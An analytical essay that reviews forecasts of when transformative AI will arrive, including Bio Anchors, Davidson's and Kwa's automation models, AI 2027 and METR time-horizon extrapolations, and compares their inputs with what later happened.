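The anchors span 13 powers of ten. The weighted result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

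Enough time has passed to check the other inputs.

| Input | Cotra's 2020 assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Useful operations per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | 1 × 10^18 (H100) to 2.3 × 10^18 (GB300) |
| Growth in operations per dollar | 32% a year | 41% to 49% a year |
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion | About $0.5 billion of chip time |
| Compute of the largest run in 2025 | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
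| Growth in spending after 2025 | 1.4-fold a year | 2.4- to 3.5-fold in the recent trend |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year | About 3-fold a year |

Cotra's forecast of the size of the largest training run five years ahead was almost exact, even though that size grew more than a thousandfold. This accuracy was partly luck, because the forecast overestimated the budget by about as much as it underestimated operations per dollar.

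The Bio Anchors forecast was furthest off on algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error to one study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, and admitted spending the least time on this input. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by then. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of the halving time for language models: 8, 6 and 7.5 months.

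The formula shows what each error cost. Under the medium-horizon anchor, two-year halvings bring the requirement down to 5 × 10^33 by 2025, which is 7.1 powers of ten above Cotra's figure for the largest run. Cotra's inputs then multiply to 2.6-fold growth a year, and the gap closes in 2042. Correcting one input at a time gives these dates:

| Corrected input | Arrival under the medium-horizon anchor |
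|---|---|
| None | 2042 |
| Operations per dollar, growing 49% a year | 2040 |
| All physical compute, growing 3.6-fold a year | 2035 |
| Algorithms, improving threefold a year since 2020 | 2032 |
| Physical compute and algorithms together | 2030 |

The error in the hardware price trend shifted the forecast date by about two years. Spending and longer training runs account for most of the seven-year shift in the third row, and algorithms alone shifted the date by ten years. The calculation omits Cotra's assumption that total algorithmic gains for this anchor can't exceed 1,000-fold. At threefold yearly progress, gains would have reached that limit in 2026. If the limit were real, faster algorithms would hardly have moved the date, but algorithmic progress has sped up this year instead of stopping.

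In 2022 Cotra moved the median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*) and raised the probability of its arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Part of the change came from correcting the hardware estimate. The original estimate used the rental price of an ageing chip, and the new one put the number of operations a dollar bought in 2020 nearly ten times higher. Extended to 2025 at the old growth rate, the new estimate gives 3.7 × 10^18 operations per dollar, somewhat above what the best chips delivered. But a tenfold correction equals only 2.4 years of growth at 2.6-fold per year.

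Most of the other reasons concerned how much computation would be needed. Cotra had originally pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, but decided that automating most of AI research would be enough, because such AI could then speed up the rest. Cotra also gave more weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of the brain would be enough, without compute-intensive training on long tasks.

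The model was also overconfident. Astral Codex Ten notes that it gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as the dates many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the evaluation group Apollo Research, blamed this on using single values for price and algorithmic trends instead of ranges. Other people's inputs gave quite different results. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with superforecasters' inputs. The superforecasters' own direct estimate was 3.75%, evidently because they did not believe that having enough compute would be sufficient to produce it.

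### Models in which AI speeds up its own research

Cotra's growth rates did not depend on how good AI became. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, AI that can do some research tasks adds to the research workforce, which speeds up progress in algorithms and chips and so produces better AI. The growth rate in the formula therefore rises as the gap closes. According to Astral Codex Ten, adding this feedback moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

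Davidson also replaced the single requirement with a gradual scale. The central estimate was 10^36 effective operations to train an AI able to do every economically valuable task, and about 10,000 times fewer for one able to do 20% of them. An earlier Astral Codex Ten review summarised the forecast as about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by value, to AI that can do them all, with clearly superhuman AI within another year.

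John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with newer data and got a date of about 2030 for full automation. Effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, not 2.5-fold, and this correction alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute requirement. He estimated that AI systems of 2024, at about 10^27 effective operations, could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's scale puts six powers of ten between the compute needed to automate 1% of tasks and 100%, so full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 operations instead of 10^36. This change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032. The error in the link between compute and ability therefore affected the date more than the error in growth, which came partly from algorithms.

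The lower requirement is not very sensitive to the guess of 2.5%. If the true share were 1%, the requirement would be about 2.5 times higher, which 12-fold growth would cover in months. The assumed distance of six powers of ten matters more, and nobody has observed an AI near the far end of it.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, took the feedback further. In it, AI automates coding early in 2027 and then improves itself to superintelligence within the year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, considered 2027 the single most likely year, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives 2028 as his median and later dates for the other contributors.

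Kokotajlo has since moved the forecast both earlier and later, sometimes changing the milestone. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI good enough that the company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
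|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI rapidly improving itself | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Changes in the hardware trend explain little of these shifts in forecast dates. The December model put full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier 2025 model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the delay to lower expectations of how far AI would speed up research before it could automate all coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date earlier, partly because the group shortened its assumed doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. The August model still used the compute forecasts from the previous December.

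The August revision also changed how the group estimated the requirement. The earlier versions relied on the time horizon an automated coder would need, which nobody knew. The new version uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and ends in the spring of 2028. If the present uplift were 1.2, near the top of the range that METR measured in a controlled study, the same growth would take 33 months. The required uplift is easier to define than a required time horizon, but the present uplift is in dispute.

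In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that the scenario's quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July they had raised this to 75%. The speed-up of research was only about 17% of what the scenario had implied, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction were much closer to its predictions.

By November, progress had gone from behind the scenario to ahead of it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters now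 expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The group based this revision on several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in research judgement gives a date before the end of 2027, even with no further acceleration. Extending Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Among the simulated runs of the group's August model that reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026, the median date was February 2027.

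The February date deserves little weight. The runs that match events make up less than 4% of the distribution and have extreme settings for several inputs at once. A model that can match events only in this way probably has a structural flaw. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw and reached no strong conclusion. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, the overall multiple is 1.3 and the part due to AI would be about 1.2, much closer to the August model's prediction.

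Davidson also moved strongly towards earlier dates after METR's assessment but is less sure what follows. Anthropic's speed-up came without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. It does not test the more moderate view that limited compute for experiments caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also be discoverable only at larger scales. Davidson thinks the evidence leaves open whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research.

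### Extending time horizons

The most direct method extends the trend in METR's time horizons without modeling compute. The forecaster chooses a task length that AI must reach, counts the doublings needed to reach it, and multiplies by the doubling time. In March 2025, when the best horizon was about one hour, Kwa and colleagues forecast that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from one hour and would take a little over four years at seven months per doubling.

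Horizons have since grown faster than that trend, so the forecast has been too slow. It is unknown what length of task matters. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A working month is 3.8 doublings from there, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4. At four months per doubling, horizons would reach a working month in the spring of 2027 and a working year in the summer of 2028. At seven months per doubling, they would reach them in the spring of 2028 and the middle of 2030.

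The link also differs between kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check are about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, rather than the four times its author had expected. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, horizons are two or three times shorter than METR's. At four months per doubling, the same trend would therefore put AI that can do typical company work about two years later than AI that can optimise programs against a clear test.

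Kwa has since argued against relying on time horizons at all. In the AI Futures Project's December model, one parameter sets whether each doubling comes more easily than the last, and changing it could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents Kwa's alternative, which has eight parameters instead of 33 and no time horizons. It has two equations:

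growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is the efficiency of algorithms, C is compute and L is the number of human researchers. AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, and E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half. People work only on the remaining tasks, so their labour on each one rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − f). Research output rises by this factor raised to the power α, which is roughly 0.1 to 0.35, so 99% automation increases labour per task 100-fold but output only 1.6- to 5-fold. Further efficiency gains become harder as S grows, to a degree set by the exponent β.

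An S-shaped function σ relates effective compute to the share of tasks AI can do, and v sets its steepness. Going from half of all tasks to 99% requires e^(4.6/v) times as much effective compute. Kwa took 1/v to be between 1.5 and 4.2, partly by asking other researchers.

| 1/v | Growth needed, from 50% to 99% of tasks | Years at 13-fold growth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,000-fold | 2.7 |
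| 2.85 | 500,000-fold | 5.1 |
| 4.2 | 240 million-fold | 7.5 |

Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improve 5-fold, for combined growth of 13-fold a year. With feedback, the model's median date for 99% automation is 2032. Some of Kwa's choices are deliberately cautious, such as never letting automation reach 100%. The model's dates are most sensitive to v and β, and both would need unfavourable values to push 99% automation past 2036.

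Kwa calls the model's inputs educated guesses and thinks testing it on data from before 2026 would not be useful, because AI did so little research before 2025. The model therefore has no track record yet. Kwa considers the two most important uncertainties to be how to measure algorithmic progress and how automated work depends on effective compute. Both concern the link between hardware and AI capability rather than the hardware trend itself.

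### When compute grows more slowly

Kwa's model already includes a slowdown. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and annual growth then falls gradually from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. The number of researchers doubles each year until 2029 and grows 10% a year after that. The median arrival year is still 2032, because most simulated runs have made much of the required progress by 2029.

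Direct extrapolations of time horizons make no allowance for a slowdown in compute growth. Horizons and compute both grew steadily from 2019, so the trend cannot show what happens if only one continues. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute, since researchers need chips for experiments. It derives that the logarithm of the time horizon must then grow in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Applied to OpenAI's projections of its compute, this model predicts that AI will reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend predicts.

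A rough version of the calculation shows why the delay can be so long. If compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2027 and spending then levels off, as financial analysts expect, compute will grow only with price-performance, about 1.5-fold a year. That is a quarter of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the time horizon takes four times as long.

| Doubling time before 2028 | Working-year horizon, no slowdown | With the slowdown |
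|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Summer 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 7 months | Mid-2030 | Mid-2037 |

The slowdown delays the forecast date by about a year and a half on the fast trend and seven years on the slow one, because the fast trend completes most of the required growth before spending levels off. A forecast of an early date therefore depends less on growth after 2028 than a forecast of a late one.

Assuming strict proportionality may be too pessimistic. Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that something besides compute can change the rate of progress, at least for a year or so. If AI labour can partly replace experiments, horizon growth will slow less than the table implies. If Davidson's moderate view of compute bottlenecks is right, this will work for a while and then stop.

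### The case for and against compute-based timelines

The best argument for starting from compute is that it is practical to forecast. People can measure it, and it changes slowly because new chips and data centres take years to build. In a guide to Cotra's report, Epoch AI describes the report's approach as treating compute as a key bottleneck, which lets forecasters estimate compute instead of answering a vague question about intelligence. Cotra's figure for the largest training run in 2025 was within about 25% of the outcome.

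Defenders add that the link has held up better than critics expected. Astral Codex Ten reviews two early objections to Cotra's report. Yudkowsky argued that some new paradigm would make its calculations irrelevant, just as nobody in 1900 could have built an aeroplane by spending more on the methods of the time. Nostalgebraist argued that the report mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. By 2026, the methods of 2020, scaled up and refined, had produced most of the progress, and Moore's law had mattered much less than spending and algorithms. However, Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates than Cotra, and nostalgebraist was right that the algorithmic forecast was weakly supported.

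The best argument against these timelines is that measuring compute precisely does not help much if nobody knows how much is enough. Cotra's anchors ranged from 10^28 to 10^41, and Crox's rerun lowered Davidson's compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude. The relationship between compute and capability also changes, as it did with reasoning models and the small training runs behind most Claude models of 2026.

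Defenders of these timelines can reply that errors in the estimated requirement matter less when growth is fast, since 15-fold annual growth covers four powers of ten in about three and a half years. They can also estimate the requirement from present systems rather than the brain, as Crox and Kwa did, which leaves a gap that shrinks every year.

Critics can answer that this replaces one unknown with another. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research run from a few per cent in METR's controlled study to twelvefold in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, and forecasts made in 2026 moved by a year or more as analysts revised that figure. Fast growth also protects a forecast from error only if it lasts until AI reaches the target. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year and algorithms stopped improving, a 10,000-fold increase would take about 23 years.
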